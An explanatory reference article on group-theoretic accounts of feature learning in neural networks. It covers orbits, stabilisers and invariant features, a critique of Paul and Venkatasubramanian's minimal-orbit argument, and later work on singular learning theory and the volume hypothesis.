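# Group-theoretic accounts of why neural networks learn invariant features and minimal orbits

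## What are orbits, stabilisers and invariant features?

Group theory is the mathematics of symmetry. A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Researchers have used group theory to explain why training gives a network some features and not others, where a feature is anything the network computes from its input, such as whether a picture has an edge at a certain spot. In the oldest of these accounts, *Why Does Unsupervised Deep Learning Work?*, Paul and Venkatasubramanian (2014) argue that a network first learns the features with the smallest orbits. Later work studies the weights that training produces, networks that learn to multiply group elements, and data that has its own symmetries. All of these accounts use a few definitions that require only school mathematics.

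### The parts of a network

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds the products and usually a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden neuron is one whose output goes to other neurons instead of forming part of the network's answer.

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Gradient descent, the usual way to lower it, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, so its hidden neurons have to carry enough information to rebuild it.

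### Groups and actions

A group is a set of transformations that can be composed and undone without leaving the set. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) starts with the rotations of a square, C₄ = {0°, 90°, 180°, 270°}. Two 90° turns make a 180° turn, and a 270° turn undoes a 90° turn. In general, a group G needs an associative way of composing elements, an identity element e that changes nothing, and, for every element g, an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it. The order of the group, |G|, is the number of its elements. A subgroup is a subset of G that is itself a group, as C₂ = {0°, 180°} is in C₄. The result of composing two elements can depend on which is applied first. For example, flipping a square and then turning it generally gives a different result from turning it and then flipping it.

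A group action is a rule by which each group element g sends each point x of a set to a point g·x. The rule must satisfy e·x = x and g·(h·x) = (gh)·x. The same group can act on many sets. For example, C₄ can act on the corners of a square, on photographs, or on a set where it leaves every point fixed.

### Orbits and stabilisers of a 2×2 image

There are 2⁴ = 16 two-by-two images in which each pixel is either lit or dark. The group C₄ acts on these images by rotation. A clockwise quarter turn moves the top-left pixel to the top right, the top-right pixel to the bottom right, and so on.

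The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the rotations can turn it into. Its stabiliser is the set of rotations that leave it exactly as it was. (Papers on loss landscapes, which study how the loss varies with the weights, write "isotropy group" for the stabiliser.) A blank image stays blank under every rotation, so its orbit has one element and its stabiliser is the whole of C₄. An image with the top-left and bottom-right pixels lit turns into the opposite diagonal after a quarter turn and comes back after a half turn. Its orbit has two elements and its stabiliser is {0°, 180°}. A single lit pixel visits all four corners, and only the 0° rotation leaves it in place. Here are all sixteen images, sorted into orbits:

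| Image | Orbit size | Stabiliser | Order of stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 4 |
| All four lit | 1 | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 4 |
| Two lit on a diagonal | 2 | 0°, 180° | 2 |
| One lit | 4 | 0° | 1 |
| Two lit side by side | 4 | 0° | 1 |
| Three lit | 4 | 0° | 1 |

In every row, the orbit size times the order of the stabiliser is four. This follows from the orbit-stabiliser theorem: for a finite group G, |orbit of x| × |stabiliser of x| = |G|.

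The proof uses cosets. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed group element gives a coset of that subgroup. The stabiliser of the diagonal image is {0°, 180°}, and composing each element with a quarter turn gives the coset {90°, 270°}, which contains exactly the rotations that carry the diagonal to the opposite diagonal. In general, two elements g and g′ send x to the same point exactly when g⁻¹g′ leaves x unchanged, which means that g and g′ lie in the same coset of the stabiliser. So each point of the orbit corresponds to one coset. The cosets do not overlap, they fill the group, and each has as many elements as the stabiliser, which gives the formula.

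It follows that the size of an orbit always divides the order of the group, so no 2×2 image has an orbit of three. We can also calculate the size of a stabiliser from the size of the orbit, which is often easier to count. In *Group Actions*, Conrad draws an X inside a regular hexagon. The hexagon has twelve rotations and reflections, which turn the figure into only three different pictures. The figure's stabiliser must therefore have 12/3 = 4 elements, so we can stop looking after finding four.

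A minimal orbit is the smallest orbit among the objects being compared, so which orbit is minimal depends on the set of objects. Among all sixteen images, the blank and fully lit images have minimal orbits. Among images with exactly two lit pixels, the diagonals have minimal orbits.

### Continuous groups

Rotations of a disc by any angle form an infinite group, and counting elements no longer helps. What replaces the count is dimension, roughly the number of independent dials one needs to specify an element. The formula becomes

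dim(G) − dim(stabiliser) = dim(orbit).

*Homogeneous spaces, Lie group actions*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, states the theorem behind this for Lie groups, which are groups whose elements vary smoothly. For example, it takes three numbers to specify a rotation of a sphere, two for the axis and one for the angle. The rotations that fix the north pole are those about the vertical axis, and specifying one takes only the angle. The orbit of the pole therefore has dimension 3 − 1 = 2. This matches the dimension of the sphere's surface, as it should, because rotations can carry the pole to any point on the surface.

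The continuous formula is coarser than the finite one. It compares dimensions rather than volumes, so it cannot rank two orbits of the same dimension. For a finite group, which has dimension zero, it gives only 0 − 0 = 0.

### Features also have orbits

A function f is invariant under a group if transforming the input never changes its value: f(g·x) = f(x). For example, rotating one of the 2×2 images doesn't change its number of lit pixels. A function is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way: f(g·x) = g·f(x). Swapping lit and dark pixels is equivariant, since rotating an image and then swapping gives the same result as swapping and then rotating. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example of each from computer vision. A classifier that detects whether a photograph contains a cat should be invariant to shifts, because the answer should not depend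 on where the cat is. A program that marks which pixels belong to the cat should be equivariant, because the marked region should move with the cat.

An invariant function is constant on each orbit. Specifying an arbitrary function on the 2×2 images takes sixteen numbers, one per image, but an invariant one needs only six, one per orbit. An invariant function can have the same value on different orbits. For example, the number of lit pixels is 2 whether the two lit pixels are diagonal or adjacent.

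Up to this point the group has moved images, and invariance has been a property of functions on images. The two meet because a group that acts on inputs also acts on the functions of those inputs. If φ is a feature, define a new feature gφ by

(gφ)(x) = φ(g⁻¹x).

Let φ be the brightness of the top-left pixel and g the clockwise quarter turn. Evaluating gφ means turning the image anticlockwise and reading the top-left pixel, which was originally at the top right. So gφ is the brightness of the top-right pixel, and the detector has moved clockwise, just as an image would. The inverse in the definition of gφ keeps the group elements in the right order. Conrad shows that if we used φ(gx) instead, applying h and then g would give φ(hgx), where an action requires φ(ghx). This makes no difference for quarter turns, but for groups in which order matters, the rule would not be an action.

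Features now have orbits and stabilisers like anything else. The top-left brightness has an orbit of four. The sum of the top-left and bottom-right brightness has an orbit of two. The total brightness has an orbit of one. In general φ is invariant exactly when gφ = φ for every g, and that is the same as having an orbit with a single point. **A fully invariant feature is a feature with a one-point orbit.**

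The orbit-stabiliser theorem also covers partial invariance. If φ is invariant under a subgroup H, its stabiliser contains H, so its orbit has at most |G|/|H| elements, and possibly fewer. For example, total brightness is invariant under the half turn, which limits its orbit to 4/2 = 2 elements. It is also invariant under the quarter turn, so its orbit contains only itself.

A feature that returns zero for every image also has a one-point orbit, but it is useless because it reveals nothing about the input. Orbit size measures only how symmetric a feature is, so an account that predicts small orbits also has to explain what rules out trivial features like this one.

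The simplest features are weighted sums, in which a neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. The four weights form a 2×2 image, called a template. Since a rotation only rearranges pixels, rotating the feature amounts to rotating the template, so the orbit of the feature matches the orbit of the template. For example, a quarter turn changes a detector for "top row brighter than bottom row" into a detector for "right column brighter than left", and its orbit has four members. A template has a one-point orbit only if all four weights are equal, so total brightness, up to a multiple, is the only invariant that a weighted sum can compute here. Computing any other invariant requires a nonlinear step.

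### Fourier frequencies on a clock face

A representation ρ assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g, so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the elements: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that no change of coordinates can split into smaller independent blocks.

A clock face shows what this means. Put a number at each of the twelve hours and let a group of twelve elements shift the numbers round the dial. As it stands, each shift is a 12×12 matrix. Now consider the waves cos(2πkt/12) and sin(2πkt/12), where t is the hour and the frequency k counts the full swings in one trip round. Shifting the cosine by s hours gives

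cos(2πk(t − s)/12) = cos(2πks/12) · cos(2πkt/12) + sin(2πks/12) · sin(2πkt/12),

which is a mixture of the same two waves. A shift never mixes one frequency with another. It only turns the pair of waves through an angle of 30ks degrees. Frequencies 1 to 5 therefore give a 2×2 block each. Frequency 0 (the same number at every hour) and frequency 6 (alternately +1 and −1) give a single number each, and 5 × 2 + 2 = 12 accounts for everything one can write on the dial. These blocks are the irreps. With complex numbers the 2×2 blocks split once more, but with real numbers they do not.

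Waves on a twelve-hour clock also have orbits under shifts. The cosine of frequency 4 repeats every three hours, so four of the twelve shifts leave it unchanged and its orbit has three elements. The cosines of frequencies 1 and 5 each have an orbit of twelve elements. On a clock with a prime number of hours, the orbit of every cosine of nonzero frequency has as many elements as the clock has hours, so orbit size cannot distinguish these frequencies.

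Irreps can have more dimensions when the order of combining group elements matters. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses the group of 120 permutations of five objects. These permutations reorder lists of five numbers and leave the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves a four-dimensional irrep, which permutes five evenly spaced vectors. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes.

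### What the group acts on

The accounts differ in what they let the group act on, and a large stabiliser means something different in each case.

Paul and Venkatasubramanian mostly have the group act on shapes in the input, such as line segments and circles, by stretching and rotating them with linear maps of the plane. A large stabiliser then means that many transformations leave the shape unchanged. If the group acts on features as functions instead, a large stabiliser means that the feature's value stays the same under many changes to the input.

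Groups can also act on a network's weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys transformations of the weights that leave the loss unchanged. The simplest is to swap two hidden neurons along with all their connections, which doesn't change the function the network computes. Three hidden neurons can be permuted in six ways, so if they all differ, the weights have an orbit of six. If two are identical, swapping them is in the stabiliser and the orbit shrinks to three. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, whose weights can also be rescaled, *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that the stabiliser contains more than the identity only if two hidden neurons are copies up to a positive rescaling or some neuron has all-zero weights. A large stabiliser here is therefore a sign that some neurons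 are redundant and a smaller network could compute the same function.

The dimension formula also applies to weights. In a linear network with h hidden neurons, any invertible h×h matrix can act on the weights without changing the output, and these matrices form a group of dimension h². *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) gives the dimension of a typical orbit, for n inputs and m outputs, as h² − max(0, h − n) · max(0, h − m). With three inputs, three outputs and two hidden neurons, the orbit has dimension 4, the same as the whole group. With four hidden neurons, it has dimension 16 − 1 = 15, so the stabiliser has dimension one.

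Even for weights, what a large stabiliser means depends on the choice of group. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, let permutations act on both the rows of a weight matrix (the hidden neurons) and its columns (the inputs). This gives 6 × 6 = 36 transformations of a 3×3 matrix. The identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is unchanged exactly when the rows and columns undergo the same permutation, so its stabiliser has six elements and its orbit has six. This large stabiliser reflects a regular pattern in the matrix rather than redundant neurons, since the rows are all different. The fixed-point subspace of a subgroup is the set of all weight settings that the subgroup leaves unchanged. For the subgroup that swaps two hidden neurons, it contains all weights for which those two neurons are identical.

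## Why would a learner find features with small orbits first?

Paul and Venkatasubramanian wrote their paper in December 2014 to explain pretraining, a way of training a deep network one layer at a time. Pretraining adds a temporary output layer to each new layer and trains the two together as an autoencoder on the output of the layer below. It then removes the temporary layer and moves on to the next layer.

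They argue that a trained autoencoder stabilises a feature by reproducing it. Training resembles a random search, which hits a large stabiliser sooner than a small one. By the orbit-stabiliser theorem, a feature with a large stabiliser has a small orbit, so a network should find features with small orbits first. On images, they argue, these features are straight edges, which the first layer of an image network usually learns. They apply the same argument to later layers, where an "edge" in the space of first-layer features corresponds to a more complicated shape in the image.

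### Reproducing a feature

A trained autoencoder turns an input image f into an output f′ ≈ f, so it is a transformation of images that nearly stabilises f. Paul and Venkatasubramanian apply this to the parts of an image as well as the whole. If the hidden neurons have learned features f₁, f₂ and so on, then the autoencoder should return f₁ when given f₁ alone.

A transformation that stabilises every part of a picture also stabilises the picture, but the converse fails. For example, a quarter turn leaves a square unchanged but moves each side onto the next. An autoencoder trained only on squares could reproduce squares and still garble a single side. Inferring that a network stabilises the parts because it stabilises the whole therefore takes an extra assumption. The assumption is more plausible when the same parts appear in many combinations, because the network then has to get each part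 right in many settings.

Another difficulty is that networks do not form a group. Paul and Venkatasubramanian replace the network with a "shadow group" of invertible transformations that approximate the network's effect on a given input. If that substitution works, the rest of the argument is about drawing elements from a group.

### Random search

For a finite group, the argument has a very clean form, which the paper does not give. Draw group elements at random until one of them leaves x unchanged. Each draw succeeds with probability |stabiliser|/|G|, so the search takes |G|/|stabiliser| draws on average, and by the orbit-stabiliser theorem that number is the size of the orbit. With the 2×2 images and their four rotations, it takes one draw to stabilise the blank image, two on average for a diagonal, and four for a single lit pixel. **The expected waiting time equals the orbit size.**

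Why think of training as a random search, though? Paul and Venkatasubramanian point out that each new training example has nothing to do with the network's current state, so the next step goes off in an almost random direction, with some guidance from the gradient. They compare this to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a space by random steps. Suppose that two sets of features, f₁, f₂, … and h₁, h₂, …, can both rebuild the input. The reconstruction error does not distinguish between them, so the network ends up with whichever set it meets first. Let B_r be the region within distance r of the current network, μ a measure of volume, and S the stabiliser of each feature. Then, roughly,

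P_f / P_h ∝ ∏ᵢ μ(B_r ∩ S_fᵢ) / ∏ⱼ μ(B_r ∩ S_hⱼ),

where P_f is the probability of finding stabilisers for all the f features, and P_h likewise for h.

Multiplying the volumes makes sense if each feature has its own independent search, say one per neuron. If a single transformation has to stabilise all the features at once, the relevant quantity is instead the volume of the stabilisers' overlap, which can be tiny even when each stabiliser is large. For example, the identity is the only linear map of the plane that fixes two edges leaving the origin in different directions.

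A more serious problem is that gradient descent does not wander until it bumps into a solution. It follows the slope of the loss from far away, so the chance of reaching a solution depends on how much of the space drains into it, which need not match the size of the solution itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, retells a case that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly: a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The link between its inputs and outputs breaks up into separate patterns. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data and a is its strength in the network, then, for suitable starting weights,

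τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a small value, a stays near zero for a while and then climbs quickly to s. Doubling s roughly halves the wait, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. Rotating the inputs and outputs can turn any of these patterns into any other, apart from its strength, so they all have orbits of the same size. Here it is the data that sets the order of learning, and orbit size plays no part.

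### Edges, circles and ellipses

Paul and Venkatasubramanian use GL₂(ℝ), the group of invertible linear maps of the plane, to show which shapes have small orbits. These maps stretch, shear, rotate and reflect the plane while keeping the origin fixed. Each is a 2×2 matrix with four free entries, so the group has dimension 4.

A matrix that fixes the edge from the origin to (1, 0) must send (1, 0) to itself, so its first column is (1, 0). The second column can be any (b, d) with d ≠ 0. The stabiliser therefore has two free numbers and dimension 2, so the orbit has dimension 4 − 2 = 2. This matches the orbit, which consists of all edges that start at the origin, because two coordinates determine where such an edge ends.

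A circle around the origin stays the same under rotations and under reflections in lines through its centre. One angle specifies each of these, so the stabiliser has dimension 1 and the orbit has dimension 3. The orbit is the set of all ellipses centred on the origin, each described by two axis lengths and a tilt. The stabiliser of an ellipse also has dimension 1, because we can squash the ellipse into a circle, rotate it, and undo the squash.

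Paul and Venkatasubramanian conclude that a random walk in GL₂(ℝ) is much more likely to hit the stabiliser of an edge than that of a circle or ellipse. They argue that a stabiliser of higher dimension has more volume under the Haar measure, the standard notion of volume on a group. But these stabilisers all have zero Haar measure in GL₂(ℝ), because a two-dimensional surface has no volume in a four-dimensional group, just as a curve has no area. The ratio P_f/P_h is therefore 0/0.

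There is a simple repair, which is to count near misses. An autoencoder only reproduces its input approximately anyway, so it is enough to land within some small distance ε of the stabiliser. In ordinary space, the points within ε of a line fill a tube with a cross-section of πε². In a group of dimension 4, the points within ε of a stabiliser of dimension d fill a volume proportional to ε^(4 − d), and 4 − d is the dimension of the orbit. So the chance of a hit scales as

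ε^(dimension of the orbit).

| Shape | Dimension of stabiliser | Dimension of orbit | Chance of a hit at ε = 0.01, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge from the origin | 2 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Circle or ellipse around the origin | 1 | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Square around the origin | 0 | 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

The edge's advantage over the circle grows as the required accuracy increases, from about 10 to 1 at ε = 0.1 to 100 to 1 at ε = 0.01 and 1,000 to 1 at ε = 0.001. The constants depend on the region B_r and on how distance between matrices is measured, but they don't matter once ε is small enough. With this repair, the third and fourth steps of the argument hold for random search.

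The ranking is still coarse. A circle and a long thin ellipse lie in the same orbit, so the account cannot rank the circle as simpler, though most people would. The square's stabiliser has eight elements, so its dimension is 0. The flower-like shape that Paul and Venkatasubramanian mention as an example of something complicated also has a finite stabiliser, so it ties with the square except for a constant factor.

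The blank image, at the other end of the table, has the smallest orbit, but it is as useless as the feature that always returns zero. Paul and Venkatasubramanian exclude it by comparing only sets of features that can rebuild the input. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation depend partly on the need to reconstruct the input. Which features can rebuild a photograph depends on what photographs contain, and rival explanations of edge detectors start from the content of photographs.

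### The rectangle

The paper's own illustration is a rectangle, which one can build from four straight edges or from two L-shapes. Paul and Venkatasubramanian write that a network will almost surely learn the edges. They do not put the rectangle through their formula, and the result is awkward for them. (The working below is this reference's own.)

The sides of a rectangle cannot all pass through the origin, so we should allow shifts as well as linear maps. Together these make the affine maps, a group of dimension 6. A line segment has two endpoints and takes four numbers to specify. Affine maps can carry any segment to any other, so its orbit has dimension 4. An L-shape has a corner and two ends, which takes six numbers, and its orbit has dimension 6. The formula multiplies the chances for the separate features, so the exponents add up:

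- four edges: 4 × 4 = 16, for a chance of about ε¹⁶
- two L-shapes: 2 × 6 = 12, for a chance of about ε¹²

At ε = 0.01, the formula favours the L-shapes by a factor of 10⁸. It favours the whole rectangle even more, because as a single feature the rectangle has an exponent of only 6. No feature can have an exponent above 6, the dimension of the group, while every edge adds 4. The formula therefore implies that the network should memorise the entire picture whenever the picture needs at least two edges.

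The best reply is that a network trains on many images, and that it can use the same edge in lots of them. Suppose the training set contains every rectangle whose sides lie on a grid of n vertical and n horizontal lines, and the network needs enough features to rebuild them all. The table gives the number of features, with the total exponent in brackets:

| n | Edges | L-shapes | Whole rectangles |
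|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (16) | 2 (12) | 1 (6) |
| 3 | 18 (72) | 18 (108) | 9 (54) |
| 4 | 48 (192) | 72 (432) | 36 (216) |
| 10 | 900 (3,600) | 4,050 (24,300) | 2,025 (12,150) |

The reply works, since edges beat L-shapes from n = 3 and whole rectangles from n = 4, but it works mainly because edges are reused. If every feature had the same exponent, edges would still beat whole rectangles from n = 6, because the network would need fewer of them. The small orbit of an edge only lowers that threshold from n = 6 to n = 4.

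Paul and Venkatasubramanian also acknowledge that their principle does not readily extend to supervised training, where a network produces a label instead of a copy of its input. There is then no map from images to images that could stabilise a feature. The first version of their paper had a broader title without the word "Unsupervised", which Nuit Blanche's *Why does Deep Learning work?* (January 2015) quoted.

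### The learning coefficient

The idea that larger targets are easier to hit does not depend on autoencoders. One can ask directly how much of the space of weights gives a low loss. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, does this for statistical models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Let v(ε) be the volume of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, Levine explains, this volume behaves like

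v(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A smaller λ means good weights are more plentiful.

In the simplest case, the best weights form a smooth surface and the loss grows as the square of the distance from it. Weights with loss below ε then lie within about √ε of the surface. If the surface has codimension k, meaning that k independent directions lead away from it, the volume of these weights scales as ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. This is the same calculation as for the stabilisers above, except that ε now limits a squared distance. If the best weights formed a stabiliser in GL₂(ℝ), the codimension would equal the dimension of the orbit, and λ would be 1 for an edge and 3/2 for a circle.

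The theory also covers cases where the lowest points of the loss form lines that cross, so there is no smooth surface and codimension alone isn't enough. Consider two losses on the square where a and b each run from −1 to 1. The loss a² + b² has a single lowest point, and the region where it is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss a²b² is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. The region where it is below ε has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has area 0.0003 and the region around the axes has area 0.22, about 700 times as much.

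Flat directions can come from any redundancy in the weights, so no group is necessary here. In Levine's example, if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the network ignores the neuron that feeds it, and that neuron's incoming weights can take any values. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats λ as a measure of how far one can compress a model. When λ is below half the number of weights, describing the model may take much less information than its size suggests.

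The theory also explains why solutions with a large volume should do well on new data, which the 2014 argument did not. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and adjusts it according to how well that setting predicts the data. Watanabe proved that after n examples, the probability near a perfect solution scales as n^(−λ), ignoring logarithmic factors. After 10,000 examples, the probability near a solution with λ = 1 is therefore about 100 times that near one with λ = 3/2. He also proved that the expected error on new data is about λ/n, so the solutions that gain the most probability also have the lowest expected error.

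This holds for Bayesian learners, and Levine lists as an open problem whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that it does in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but gets new data right only much later, and suddenly. Their networks have one hidden layer of neurons that square their input, and they learn to add two numbers on a clock with p hours. For the early phase, when the weights have barely moved, Cullen and colleagues prove that λ = r/2, as in the codimension rule, where r is the number of independent directions in weight space that change the output.

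In their main experiment, they trained networks with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons from 100 random starts, and estimated λ near the current weights using only the training data. The estimate rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new data rose sharply. This fits the idea that the network moves from a memorising solution to one that takes up more volume.

Cullen and colleagues' evidence that generalising solutions have a smaller λ than memorising ones comes from their measured curve, not their formulas. For this network, the formulas give λ of at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising one, which is the opposite order. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the first was calculated with the input weights fixed and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it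 has, which would lower the second figure. They say they have not shown why gradient descent would move towards generalising solutions.

### Do randomly sampled networks resemble trained ones?

A more direct test removes gradient descent. The volume hypothesis holds that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that do not. If so, one could draw weights at random, keep the first set that fits the data, and expect it to do about as well as a trained network. Researchers call this procedure Guess and Check.

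Nobody could find a trained language model by sampling weights at random. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put the chance that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They are unsure how accurate such estimates are, but no plausible correction would make it feasible to find the model by luck. The 2014 picture of a search that stops when it happens to hit a stabiliser therefore can't be literally right for networks of this size. Training has to follow the gradient to low-loss regions, and volume can at most influence which of them it reaches.

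Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, which they think is probably false for real networks, training picks weights just as a Bayesian learner would. In the weaker version, volume determines how likely training is to reach each separate low-loss region, but not where in that region it ends up. As a test, they trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a second copy with an extra penalty that pushed it to do badly on some held-out images. This "poisoned" copy had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. The result supports a link between volume and generalisation, but doesn't show that volume is why gradient descent found the better network.

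Researchers have run Guess and Check on small networks, and they disagree about the result. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Chiang and colleagues found in 2022 that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in that experiment, and gradient descent did better in their own tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics and found that the most common low-loss networks often matched or beat trained ones. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

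Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, because Guess and Check soon becomes too slow with more, while Yang and colleagues had used many more. Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that measuring volume means counting networks. Even their smallest network had 2^75,958 possible settings, too many to check, so they used a random walk, in runs of up to 645 hours. The walk flips a few weights at a time and rejects moves towards accuracy levels it has already visited often. Once it visits all levels equally, the number of networks at each level can be calculated from how strongly the walk had to be steered away from that level.

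For random sampling, they used the most common test accuracy among networks with a perfect training score. Here are the figures for their smallest network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), where guessing scores 10%. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
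|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grows, so volume matters more when there is more data. This would reconcile the earlier results. The gap in percentage points does generally shrink, but for a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The ratio of errors on MNIST rises with more data, so random sampling falls further behind in relative terms. Across their three network designs, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points at 600 images. Most of what random sampling achieves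 must come from the design of the network and the data, and gradient descent improves on that.

The shape of the network also matters. Alexander and colleagues proved this for matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements and the network is a product of d weight matrices. As the layers get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than ignoring the data, because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured part gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent provably does well in a two-layer case of this kind with no nonlinear step.

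More depth has the opposite effect. If the hidden matrix has rank one (every row is a multiple of a single row), the chance that Guess and Check fails to recover it falls in proportion to 1/d. A long product of random matrices is usually close to rank one, so in this case most of the volume happens to lie near the right answer. With a different hidden matrix, the same volume could favor a wrong answer, so volume helps only when the network's design suits the task.

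A larger volume does not always mean better generalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares solutions from training on small and large data sets. When volume is measured using the small set's loss, the solutions from the small set take up the most volume, yet those from the large set do better on new data. Volume may still affect which solution a network finds, but this result counts against using volume alone to judge how good the solution is.

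Grokking looks like a counterexample to the claim that a learner finds the larger target first, since the network reaches the memorising solution long before the generalising one. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* finds that the generalising states have the larger volume here, by a wider margin than in earlier work on other tasks. It compares gradient descent to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass, because the weights get stuck in a memorising solution before they can reach the more plentiful generalising ones. The paper also introduces an experimental optimiser, built from the same kind of random walk that Pakman and colleagues used to count networks, which eliminated the long delay before generalisation.

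## Can a neural network be treated as a group acting on shapes?

The orbit-stabiliser theorem holds for groups, and neural networks do not form a group, because much of what they do cannot be undone. A light switch with three operations (leave it alone, turn it on, turn it off) is a small example of how the theorem can fail without inverses. Turning the light on erases whether it was on before, so no operation undoes it. If the light is on, the operations can put it in two states, and two of them (leaving it alone and turning it on) keep it on. The theorem would require 2 × 2 = 4 operations, but there are only three.

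Autoencoders also generally lack an inverse, which every element of a group must have. An ideal autoencoder A would leave its own reconstructions unchanged, so A(A(x)) = A(x). If A had an inverse, applying it to both sides would give A(x) = x for every x. The only ideal autoencoder that belongs to a group is therefore the one that copies every input, including pure noise.

Paul and Venkatasubramanian try to avoid this problem with shadow groups. They treat images as shapes in a low-dimensional space, where an invertible map can stand in for the network. Some of their proofs fail but are easy to fix. The step from the volume of a set of matrices to the volume of a set of networks looks much harder to fix.

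### Images as figures

A black-and-white image with N × N pixels is a list of N² numbers, but it is also a drawing on a plane, which has two dimensions at any resolution. Paul and Venkatasubramanian call this plane the intrinsic space of the image. Formally, an image is a function φ that gives a brightness to each point x of an input space X. The intrinsic space is S = X × ℝ, and each of its points pairs a position with a brightness. A grey-scale image is a surface in three dimensions, with brightness as its height. A black-and-white image does not need the brightness axis, so it is the set of lit points in the plane. A figure is any subset of S.

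The aim is to make the group small. The matrix of an invertible linear map of the plane has four entries, while the matrix of a linear map of 28 × 28 images has 784² = 614,656. If the small group can replace the large one, the calculations with edges and circles apply to networks.

### An invertible substitute for the network

The first step is a lemma that any network can be approximated by an invertible one. Paul and Venkatasubramanian consider a network with one hidden layer, W₂σW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid never gives two inputs the same output, so only the matrices can make the network non-invertible. Any square matrix has an invertible matrix arbitrarily close to it. If the hidden layer is wider than the input, one can make W₁ square by adding columns of zeros, then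 change it slightly to make it invertible.

A narrow hidden layer is the harder case, although they call it easier and say that it needs no added columns. With 784 pixels and 30 hidden neurons, W₁ has 30 rows and 784 columns, and no matrix of that shape has an inverse. The network gives many different images the same output.

The lemma still holds if we add 754 hidden neurons with tiny weights. In two dimensions, this is like replacing the map (x, y) → (x, 0) with (x, y) → (x, 0.001y). The outputs are nearly the same, but the new map keeps the information that the original discards, since multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000 recovers y. A narrow autoencoder has to select features because it lacks room for the whole image. The lemma is true as a statement about outputs, but it replaces this network with one that has room for the whole image and so doesn't need to select features.

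The same trick is necessary for ReLU. Paul and Venkatasubramanian write that their theory carries over to ReLU, but this lemma holds for ReLU only if we give negative inputs a small slope.

### From figures to points

A network transforms whole images, and it isn't obvious where it sends a single point of S. Suppose the same pixel has brightness 0.5 in two noisy images. A network that removes noise might change it to 0.9 in the first, where the surroundings are bright, and to 0.1 in the second, where they are dark. A map of S can't do this, because it sends each point to only one place.

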